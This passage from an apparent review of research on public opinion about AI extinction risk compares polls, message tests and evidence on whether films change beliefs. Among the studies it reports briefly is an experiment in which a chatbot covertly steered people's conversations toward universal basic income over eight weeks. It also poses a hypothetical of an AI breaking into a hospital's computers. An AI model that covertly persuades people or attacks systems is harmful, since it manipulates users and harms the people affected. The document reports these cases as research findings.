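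The post's full title adds that "the curve is steepening", but the evidence for that is much weaker. Awareness rose by 9 points in the 20 months to December 2025, or 0.45 points a month, and then by 10 points in about eight months, or 1.25 points a month. The difference between those rates is 0.8 points a month, about 1.4 times its standard error of 0.56. If the true rate had not changed, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. Both rates also depend on the December 2025 survey. If that sample had too few people who thought of AI, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast. The post dates the latest survey only as "today", taken here to be August, but a July date would raise the difference to only 1.6 standard errors. The Existential Risk Observatory itself calls the acceleration somewhat speculative.

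These calculations assume random samples, which the organisation did not have. It recruited people through Prolific, a website where anyone can sign up to take paid studies, and accepted only adults fluent in English. Roser (2026) left out all opt-in panels of this kind from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, a comparison of polls for Our World in Data, because their results can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked the same question of a panel it had recruited at random, 3% agreed.

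People paid to answer online surveys probably see more AI news than most people. If that bias stayed the same from year to year, the trend would still be real, but Prolific's membership may have changed since 2022. The results are therefore stronger evidence that awareness rose a great deal among people like these than that 34% of the American public is now aware. Otto, who reported the December 2025 result for the organisation, noted that some participants did not take every question seriously and that some answers were contradictory.

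Even an accurate figure would show only which risks come to mind when people are asked about extinction, a subject most of them rarely think about. Someone who lists nuclear war, climate change and AI may think all three very unlikely. Others may know the arguments about AI well but have used their three answers on nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic.

### Whether people are concerned

Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, Park (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has stayed near that level since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. The newest survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error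 of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026), so it would have detected a rise of even five or six points.

Concern in Pew's surveys thus stayed flat while the share of Prolific respondents naming AI as a cause of extinction more than doubled. Both results can be right. Pew asks about AI in daily life, which probably makes people think of chatbots, faked videos and their jobs. Its question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. A man who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. The total can also stay level while groups move in different directions. Park reports that concern among young adults has kept rising, so it has presumably eased a little among some older people.

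Roser compared five recent American surveys, all with random samples, to see how much the wording mattered. Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose in June 2026, while only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm than good. The positive share was almost four times as large as in Pew's survey, while the negative share was nearly the same. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the middle option, since a person can expect AI to do good without feeling excited about it. But more people were negative than positive in all five surveys, and that finding is much more reliable than any single percentage.

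Pew's wording has changed too. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that these learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. These mild examples may have made people less worried than the words "artificial intelligence" alone would have. Comparisons that start in 2021 may therefore overstate how much opinion has shifted, but the lack of change since 2023 is unaffected if the wording stayed the same.

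Questions about extinction vary even more. The 73% in September 2026 comes from another Quinnipiac poll, quoted by Roser, in which 38% of people were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That is fair, but they may not think the risk is large, because someone can be somewhat concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance. When a pollster asked voters a few months earlier whether AI was likely to make humanity extinct, 27% said it was.

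*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents chose "too fast" in an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Even this popular answer is weak evidence of which danger people have in mind, because a graphic designer worried about losing clients and a computer scientist worried about losing control of the machines could both give it.

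### How high AI ranks

The 27% figure is from a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, described in Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The poll is especially useful because it measured both what people believed about AI risk and how highly the same people ranked AI as an issue. Only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

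That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction was likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of those who thought it likely. Among all other voters, about 5% ranked AI that high. Rounding makes both figures imprecise, so there may be no real difference between them. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on how highly voters ranked it.

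Saying that people "don't care" is still too harsh, because a voter who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, does care about it. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the distant future, or have answered a strange question without much thought. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affecting their own lives. That is plausible, but the poll did not test it.

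Open questions give even lower figures. Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 adults in July and asked them to name the most important problem facing the country. The government and poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration with 12%, and the economy and the cost of living with 11% each. After weighting, three of the 1,200 named the advancement of computers or technology. That category stayed at or below 1% every month from January to July. In October 1945, by comparison, 2% of Americans ranked control of the atomic bomb first. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections.

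In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to take up AI as a cause, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, in this survey and others. But respondents were less concerned about AI than about war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

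In its press release for the survey, *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the Seismic Foundation announced that the public was "ready to mobilize". That is optimistic, given how low the public ranks AI among its concerns, although the foundation was referring mainly to five groups that it thought closest to taking action. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a better defence, arguing that people see AI as part of a larger set of pressures on their lives. A father who fears that AI will take his job may tell a pollster that his main worry is unemployment, and a ranking of problems will then miss his concern about AI. This can explain only a little of Gallup's result, because just 1% of Americans named unemployment in July 2026.

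How highly people rank AI also depends on how the question is worded. GZERO Media (2026) reports a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a British research firm. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Gallup asked about problems "today" and let people think of their own answers, while Public First asked about the next five years, when many people expect AI to matter more. The same person could easily leave AI out when talking to Gallup and include it for Public First. Politicians facing an election next month will probably pay more attention to what voters want today.

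### What people understand

Americans are hearing more about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from a research institute at Stanford University, cites Pew surveys in which the share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025. It also cites surveys by the polling company Ipsos in which about two-thirds of people across 30 countries say they have a good understanding of what AI is. That share, which is based on self-assessment, has barely changed since 2022.

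*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin survey that tested some of this knowledge. The report was published in June 2026, but the 2,519 respondents answered in October 2025, so the results don't reflect events in 2026. People did fairly well on the everyday faults of chatbots. About 74% agreed that an AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, and 68% rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up. But only 51% rejected the claim that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written.

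Respondents were less sure about control. About 42% agreed that generative AI systems, which produce text and images, "can only do what humans tell them to do". A third disagreed, and a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed. Norbert Wiener had attacked much the same assumption in 1960. Anyone who holds it will find it hard to explain how an AI could escape its makers' control, the scenario the most alarming warnings describe. But the statement is loosely worded, and some people who agreed may only have meant that a chatbot waits for a request before it answers.

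None of these surveys asked people to explain in their own words how AI might cause a catastrophe. Gallup used a similar question in 1978 to test understanding of IVF. Without such a question about AI, there is less evidence on how well people understand the risk than on how much it concerns them.

Eom and colleagues also found that 49% of Americans saw AI as a high risk to society, but only 35% saw it as a high risk to the average American and 24% to themselves. This may help explain why concern about AI does not lead to a high ranking, since people would understandably worry more about their own rent if they expect AI to harm somebody else.

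| What the question measures | What Americans answered | Source and date | How the public looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 34% name AI among three likely causes of extinction | Existential Risk Observatory, 2026 | Increasingly aware |
| Concern about daily life | 52% are more concerned than excited | Park, June 2026 | Worried, but no more than in 2023 |
| Concern about survival | 73% are very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac in Roser, September 2026 | Alarmed |
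| Belief | 27% think extinction from AI is likely | Jain, May–June 2026 | Divided |
| Salience, two top issues | 6% include AI | Jain, May–June 2026 | Mostly indifferent |
| Salience, most important problem | Under 0.5% name computers or technology | Gallup, July 2026 | Indifferent |
| Understanding | 42% think generative AI can only do what humans tell it to | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Often uninformed |

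A campaigner can cite the 73% figure as evidence of public support, and an industry lobbyist can cite Gallup for the other side. Whether ethical debate lags behind the technology also depends on which survey result is used. Many Americans are worried about advanced AI before the most powerful systems exist, which is early by most standards. But they have not yet made it a political priority, and many may not understand how the danger would arise.

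### Experts and the public

AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the general public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. According to The Next Web (2026), 56% of the experts and 17% of the public thought AI would be good for the country over the following two decades. The AI Index reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, while 69% of experts and 21% of the public expected it to have a positive impact on the economy. The gap was smallest on elections, where very few people in either group expected AI to help.

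The AI Index reports forecasts of AI progress that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from experts and the public. Where the two groups' forecasts of AI's abilities differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The typical expert thought that AI would assist with about 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's figure was 10%. The AI Index's list of highlights gives 80% for experts, which appears to be a misprint. Many people seem to fear AI more than experts do while expecting less of it. Experts know more about the systems, but many of them also make a living from AI, and knowing how a model works does not make someone an authority on the labour market.

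These comparisons concern jobs, the economy and daily life, and the AI Index chapter on public opinion doesn't cover extinction. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 AI researchers in 92 countries, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that public debate gives extinction too much prominence.

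The 3% figure covers only the few researchers who ranked extinction first, so it does not show how many think extinction is possible. A researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% might still name misinformation because it is already happening. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, and some of them may have had catastrophe in mind. The survey is also more than two years old, and only about one in twenty invited researchers completed it.

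Comparing the 3% with the 34% on Prolific doesn't show that the public worries about extinction more than researchers do. The Existential Risk Observatory asked specifically about extinction and allowed three answers, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked about AI in general and allowed only one. If each group had been asked the other's question, researchers might have had the higher figure.

### Outside Europe and North America

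People in many Asian countries are more hopeful. The Ipsos surveys in the AI Index found the most excitement in China and Indonesia, and in both countries fewer than half of people said AI products made them nervous. In India, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country in the survey, while excitement rose by 2 points. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 38% of people in advanced economies thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks and 37% thought the reverse. In emerging economies, half thought the benefits were greater.

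Part of this difference may come from who answers the surveys. The AI Index warns that Nigerian respondents to the Melbourne survey were disproportionately urban and well educated. This problem is likely to affect any online survey in a country where many people are rarely online. The hopefulness also has limits. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that a Pew survey of 37 countries found a mix of concern and excitement overall, but pessimism about jobs and inequality.

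Many people have heard little about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, summarised in HispanicAd's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a median of 34% of adults had heard a lot about AI, 47% a little and 14% nothing. Questions about extinction are especially rare in surveys outside rich countries. Dreksler and colleagues found the Global South "starkly underrepresented" in surveys on AI, so claims about global opinion on existential risk rest mostly on surveys of Americans and Europeans.

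### What caused the changes

Surveys are better at showing that opinion changed than why. Pew's largest increase in concern, 14 points between 2022 and 2023, came as ChatGPT spread, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Any of these could have raised concern, as could using a chatbot that made things up. Pew did not ask people what had changed their minds, and they might not have known.

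The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and the widely reported incidents of summer 2026 caused the latest rise in awareness it measured. The timing is consistent with this, but the two surveys were about eight months apart, and many other events in between could have contributed. Monthly surveys could at least have shown whether awareness rose before or after the incidents. Dreksler and colleagues count the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in this research.

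Even with more frequent surveys, campaigners could not tell how much of a rise in awareness they had caused. Suppose a group runs advertisements about AI risk in the same month that an AI breaks into a hospital's computers, and awareness rises by ten points. The advertisements, the break-in or both could have caused the rise. To measure the advertisements' effect, the group would have needed to choose at random who saw them, then ask people who had and hadn't seen them the same questions.

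## Experiments on changing what people believe about AI and other dangers

Only some studies of AI risk randomly assign people to see a warning, and most of those measure beliefs within minutes of reading. Others survey people before and after a talk or film, which makes it hard to rule out other causes of any change in belief.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that such warnings distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website for paid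 studies.

Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read that AI might cause a catastrophe, another read about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

People who had read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment they also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. People still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

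In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how much present harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all 69 were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. Together the experiments give good reason to doubt that extinction warnings distract readers much from present harms, though they do not rule out a small effect.

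One weakness is that the control group read nothing, so some of the effect may come from reading any bad news about AI. The experiments also measured distraction only among readers, who could rate every danger highly. But newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so editors and ministers could neglect present harms even if readers go on worrying about them. The result doesn't show how people who hear a lot about biased algorithms respond when asked to take extinction seriously.

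### Choosing among eighteen messages

Trippenbach and colleagues had found in their survey of five countries that people rank AI below many other problems, and they wanted to know which messages would get people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

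They used a method called best-worst scaling. Suppose Denise, the bus driver, sees four messages on a screen:

- **A:** AI could take your job.
- **B:** Chatbots could harm your children.
- **C:** AI could make the rich richer and everyone else poorer.
- **D:** AI could end the human race.

She picks A as the message most likely to make her do something, such as sign a petition, and D as the least likely. Four messages make six pairs, and her two choices give the order of five: A above B, C and D, and both B and C above D. Only the order of B and C is unknown, and a later screen may settle that.

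Each respondent saw 15 screens of four messages chosen at random, so each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. The simplest score for a message is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as best minus the share in which they picked it as worst. If people picked a message as best in 1,200 of its 3,500 appearances and as worst in 500, it would score 34% minus 14%, or 20%. This method has an advantage over rating scales because respondents can't rate every message as important.

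The messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, which did well however they were worded. Those about existential risk came last, ranking worst or second worst in most groups, though 18–24-year-olds put them fourth of the six.

Three messages are a small sample for a whole theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero. The low score for existential risk could also be partly due to the wording of three sentences.

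The scores measure only how the messages compare with each other, not whether they changed what people believe or do. Every screen produces one best and one worst choice, so the average score is zero whether all 18 messages persuaded people or none did. Denise may think extinction quite likely and still pick the message about jobs, because she can imagine losing hers. She also had no petition to sign, and only predicted what would make her sign one. Trippenbach and colleagues report a reason to doubt such predictions. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

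The four researchers work in advocacy and communications. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, one at Blue State, a campaign agency, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They have experience with this kind of test, but they also want the public to mobilise, and they recommend the strategy that their own results favour. In their defence, they worry about extinction themselves and write that warnings about it had moved them to act, so people in their position would have hoped for a better result for that theme.

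### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares explain the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a conversation for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

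Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after, and could match the two sets of answers for 89 people. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar permanent loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose among seven ranges, and the researchers counted each range as its midpoint, so a move from 40–60% to 60–80% counted as a rise of 20 points. Most people, 54 of the 89, chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

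| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row reflects only two people changing their minds, too few to show that experts become less worried. The pattern among the others is clearer, and it makes sense that people would learn most from an argument they hadn't heard. But the poll asked about earlier exposure only after the event. Someone who learned a lot from the talk might have decided afterwards that they had known very little before it, which would produce some of the same pattern even if newcomers were no easier to persuade.

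The audience was also far from typical. Its members chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate beforehand was around 50%, against 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group at a different lecture, and nobody polled the audience again a week later. Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote both the book and the study, and people who have just spent an hour listening to him may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The talk probably did change some minds, but the study is weak evidence of how it would affect people who had no wish to hear it.

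### Arguments on the page

Written arguments have had smaller effects. In a 2024 survey that its organisers called small and scrappy, about 500 Americans each read one of eleven short arguments (AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*). On average, the arguments for AI risk raised people's estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment by about 1.3 percentage points. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest did not change it.

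One of the eleven arguments, included as a dummy, was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling. This suggests that many of them were not judging the arguments very closely, and that polling people on whether a warning is "compelling" may measure little.

Counterarguments made a large difference. In an early round with only 40 people, each argument came with objections, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When the organisers removed the objections, estimates rose overall. A campaign that tests its message without objections may therefore overestimate its effect, because people usually hear objections in public debate.

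The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, which is awkward for campaigners who rely on statements signed by famous scientists. A reader of the survey suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because the argument mentioned that they might put the chance of extinction at 5%, while the average participant had started at 24%.

Longer texts seem to change beliefs more. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues had 97 Americans read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Afterwards these people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a real change than no change, was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for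 safety testing.

The result for society is more trustworthy than the one for safety testing, because people answered the same question before and after reading the articles. The questions about safety testing differed, so some of the change may come from the questions. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles changed people's views about humans losing control of AI, so they seem to have made people think worse of AI in general without clearly persuading them of that danger. Here too, the researchers compared people's answers only with their own earlier answers.

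The main part of the study was an experiment in which another 718 people read neutral articles about AI. Some articles described the systems as thinking and making decisions, while others used plainer terms. The wording made little or no difference to the readers' views. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's content probably matters more than its style.

### What *The Day After* did

People who want to warn the public about AI often look to *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack that destroys Kansas City and much of the surrounding area. *Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, an online essay, repeats the claim that the film contributed to President Reagan's turn towards arms control. According to Netflix Junkie's *‘The AI Doc’ 2026 Draws Inspiration from ‘The Day After’*, Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, has compared the film to *The AI Doc*,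 a 2026 documentary in which he appears. Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After* among the films that mobilised the public.

About 100 million people watched the film on 20 November 1983. *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes how much both sides expected of it. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, which would have stopped the superpowers from adding to their arsenals, organised viewing parties. Conservatives feared mass hysteria, and doctors cleared their schedules for distressed viewers, but the telephone hotlines received few calls.

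Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans that evening, before and after the broadcast. The film did not transform views on weapons or nuclear war. They also tracked messages to the White House, Congress and antinuclear groups, and found no sign of a new movement. Support for Reagan unexpectedly rose, perhaps partly because Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film to explain that avoiding such a war was the whole point of American policy. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll in which support for the freeze also stayed the same. William Adams, one of the researchers on the telephone study, taught there, so this may be the same evidence.

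Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. By then, nuclear war was more salient to respondents, and they were more likely to intend to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had seen the film. They also thought their own actions less likely to help, rated their chances of survival lower, and were less keen to survive at all.

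The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things and started at different times. Crossen and colleagues concentrated on opinions about policy, while Schofield and Pavelchak also asked about feelings, intentions and how much people thought about the subject. Americans had heard about the film for weeks before the broadcast, so a survey that began that evening would miss any effect the publicity had already had. Schofield and Pavelchak found many of the changes in people who never watched, and attributed this to the controversy. But their design also has a problem, because the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, and that could have frightened people whether or not they had seen the film.

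Opinion also had limited room to move. Polls in 1982 had already found that as many as eight in ten Americans supported a freeze. Powell shows in a master's thesis on the period that expectations of nuclear war had peaked that same year and were falling when the film appeared. Viewers were already familiar with the danger, much as Eberhart's interviewees had been in 1946.

Craig (2023), in *‘The Day After’*, argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Reagan wrote in his diary that the film left him "greatly depressed". But in the same entry, which Williams (2018) quotes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, he concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war, which was roughly what he already believed. He continued to station new missiles in Europe and ordered faster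 work on missile defence. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

The film may have affected Reagan more slowly, but such an effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened. That same November, the Soviet military had nearly mistaken a NATO exercise for the start of an attack, and from 1985 he had a new Soviet leader to negotiate with. Even if the film did change his mind, he saw it at Camp David more than a month before the public did, so this would be a good reason to show films to presidents but little reason to show them to the public.

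The primary studies therefore support a weaker claim than the one people now make. The film and the controversy around it got Americans thinking about nuclear war and gave existing campaigners something to organise around. More than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil in Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the story takes place. But most viewers seem to have interpreted the film to fit what they already believed, as readers in Kahan's nanotechnology experiment did with balanced information. A television programme interviewed two families, one that supported the nuclear freeze and one that opposed it. Both agreed that the film was against nuclear deterrence, and each came away surer of its own position.

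### How long effects last

*The Age of Stupid* is a 2009 film in which a man living alone in the ruined world of 2055 looks back at how people failed to stop climate change. Howell followed a group of British viewers over a long period. At first the film made them more concerned, more motivated to act and more confident that they could do something. None of these effects measurably persisted, and the viewers did not always do what they had said they would.

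This is a serious problem for the studies of AI, most of which took no measurements after the first day. An experiment that measures people's views an hour after a warning might find a large effect even if they forget the message within months.

A film can also make people more concerned about a danger while leaving them with a worse understanding of it. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) reports a survey of people at screenings of *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which the climate collapses into a new ice age within days. Researchers questioned some people before the film and others after it. The second group wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases, but were less likely to understand the science correctly. A film about a sudden robot uprising could easily have the same effect on how people think about AI.

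Experiments also differ from ordinary life because participants have to pay attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) measured how much this matters for a subject other than AI risk. Over eight weeks, a chatbot slipped universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, into people's everyday conversations, with very little effect on their opinions. When researchers instead had 1,406 people hold one open conversation with a chatbot inside a survey, opinion moved by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about ten times as much. If the effect of the headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 0.28 points to about 0.03. A headline is not a hidden message, so the reduction need not be the same size, but some reduction is very likely. However, the study also found one effect, of about a tenth of a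 standard deviation, that was still there after three weeks.

In 2026 campaigners put a lot of effort into video. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic in 2022 and founded the non-profit Palisade Research, decided that the field now had plenty of research and needed people to explain it. Ladish appeared in a viral video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in the trailer for *The AI Doc*, which had 5.8 million views by April. The view count measures reach, which is only the first step towards changing people's minds.

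It is also unclear whether video persuades better than text. *Let's Get Reel* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with written versions of the same material in an experiment on foreign policy. The researchers expected the video to provoke the strongest emotions, but it didn't. Bottan and Preuss (2026) may provide a better test for AI with *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial of about 1,500 people that they registered in June. They planned to show some participants a video on how technology can replace workers, others a video on how it can make workers more productive, and a control group a video on an unrelated economics topic. The outcomes include what participants think and whether they sign up for training. Bottan and Preuss have not yet posted results, and because the trial concerns jobs, it will not show whether a video about catastrophe persuades people.

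### Catastrophe or nearby harms?

Campaigners disagree about whether to tell the public that AI might kill everyone or to talk about harms closer to everyday life, such as those to jobs and children.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue for emphasizing nearby harms because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that could happen to them. A parent can imagine a chatbot harming their child much more easily than a machine taking over the world. They also think that worry about nearby harms can lead to laws that help with more dangerous systems. If a chatbot harms a child, legislators might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would be useful against those systems too.

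They acknowledge that nobody has shown experimentally that the psychological mechanisms they describe operate in the case of AI, and that a campaign about children might lead only to age limits on chatbots. They argue that *The Day After* worked, despite being about mass death, because people in 1983 knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. But the film did little to change views on policy, so there may be less to explain than they think.

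Others object to catastrophic warnings because they think the danger is speculative. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* disagrees with that editorial and argues that the bigger the possible harm, the lower the probability at which people should take it seriously. For example, passengers would not board a plane with a one in a hundred chance of crashing, even though it would probably land safely.

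Another reason to talk about catastrophe is that it could also affect which policies the public asks for. Voters who fear for their jobs may demand retraining or unemployment benefits, and a government could provide both without slowing the development of superintelligence. Only people who know about the larger danger have a reason to support measures aimed at it. Honesty is a further reason. If campaigners think that extinction is the main danger but talk about jobs because that message tests better, people who find out may stop trusting them on either subject.

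Some of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people believe about AI, Trippenbach and colleagues measured which message people prefer, and the Harvard poll measured estimates of probability, which can rise without changing what anyone does. Denise could read an extinction headline, rate AI as more dangerous than before, stay just as worried about scams, and still choose the message about jobs as the one that would make her sign a petition. Her answers would fit the results of both of the first two studies. A campaigner who cites the Harvard poll to show that warning of catastrophe "works" doesn't really contradict one who cites the message test to show that it doesn't.

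Warnings about current AI risks don't have to compete with warnings about future catastrophe. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi argues that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". That is sound advice for a newspaper or a school, but less useful for a thirty-second advertisement, which has room for only one message.

People also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and about whether laws against near-term harms would do much to prevent one. Message testing and public surveys cannot settle these questions.

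An experiment could still show which message makes people care more about AI months later. Researchers would randomly assign people a message about jobs, extinction or something unrelated. Three months later, they would ask them to rank the country's problems and count how many had written to a politician. In the 2026 poll of voters, 6% put AI among their top two issues. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 8%, researchers would need about 2,500 people in each group, or 7,500 in all, plus more to allow for dropouts.

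## What sudden events do to public attention

News of an accident or a product launch sometimes reaches a whole country on the same day. An experiment can isolate a message's effect on a few thousand people, but it cannot show how a country responds to news on that scale. These events have no control group, so researchers have to compare opinion before and after them, or between countries they affected differently.

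### Why attention rises and fades

The journalist Alvin Toffler coined the term "future shock" in 1965 and made it the title of a book in 1970. That year Kirkus Reviews explained it as the "shattering stress and disorientation" of people who go through too much change too quickly. Toffler was writing about individuals more than institutions. A country could have good laws ready for a new technology, and the change could still overwhelm millions of its people. If he was right, people would be least able to judge a technology when it arrived, and a slower arrival would help even without prior debate.

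Ted Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, argues that the opposite of Toffler's prediction happened, and that the upheavals of the 1960s had come from people rather than machines. Toffler's idea is hard to test because almost any strong reaction could count as shock. But it suggests that people's reactions to a sudden danger will depend little on its size, and researchers can check that with polls.

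Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, was more interested in how the public loses interest. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, list its five stages, which in plain terms are these:

1. Experts know about a problem, but the public pays it little attention.
2. Something alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem.
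3. People realise what a solution would cost them.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. The issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest", in Downs's words, which the political scientist Matthew Cahn quotes.

Downs expected the cycle only for problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are not exciting enough to stay in the news. Some of AI's present harms fit this description well. Illustrators who lose work to image generators are a minority, and millions of people enjoy using the generators. Human extinction would hurt everyone, but the risk is also hard to keep in the news because no one has been hurt yet.

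The agencies and programmes that people set up during a public alarm often outlast it, even when the alarm is short. Peters and Hogwood found that organisational activity in government peaked when public concern was highest or immediately afterwards.

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon sought to explain why only some alarms lead to action. He thought that awareness of a problem, workable proposals and a favourable political mood develop more or less separately, and that policy changes when advocates bring them together during a brief window of opportunity. A focusing event, a sudden, widely noticed event that moves an issue up the agenda, can open that window. But Kingdon thought that a disaster seldom does so alone, and that it has more effect if it confirms an existing worry or if similar events follow.

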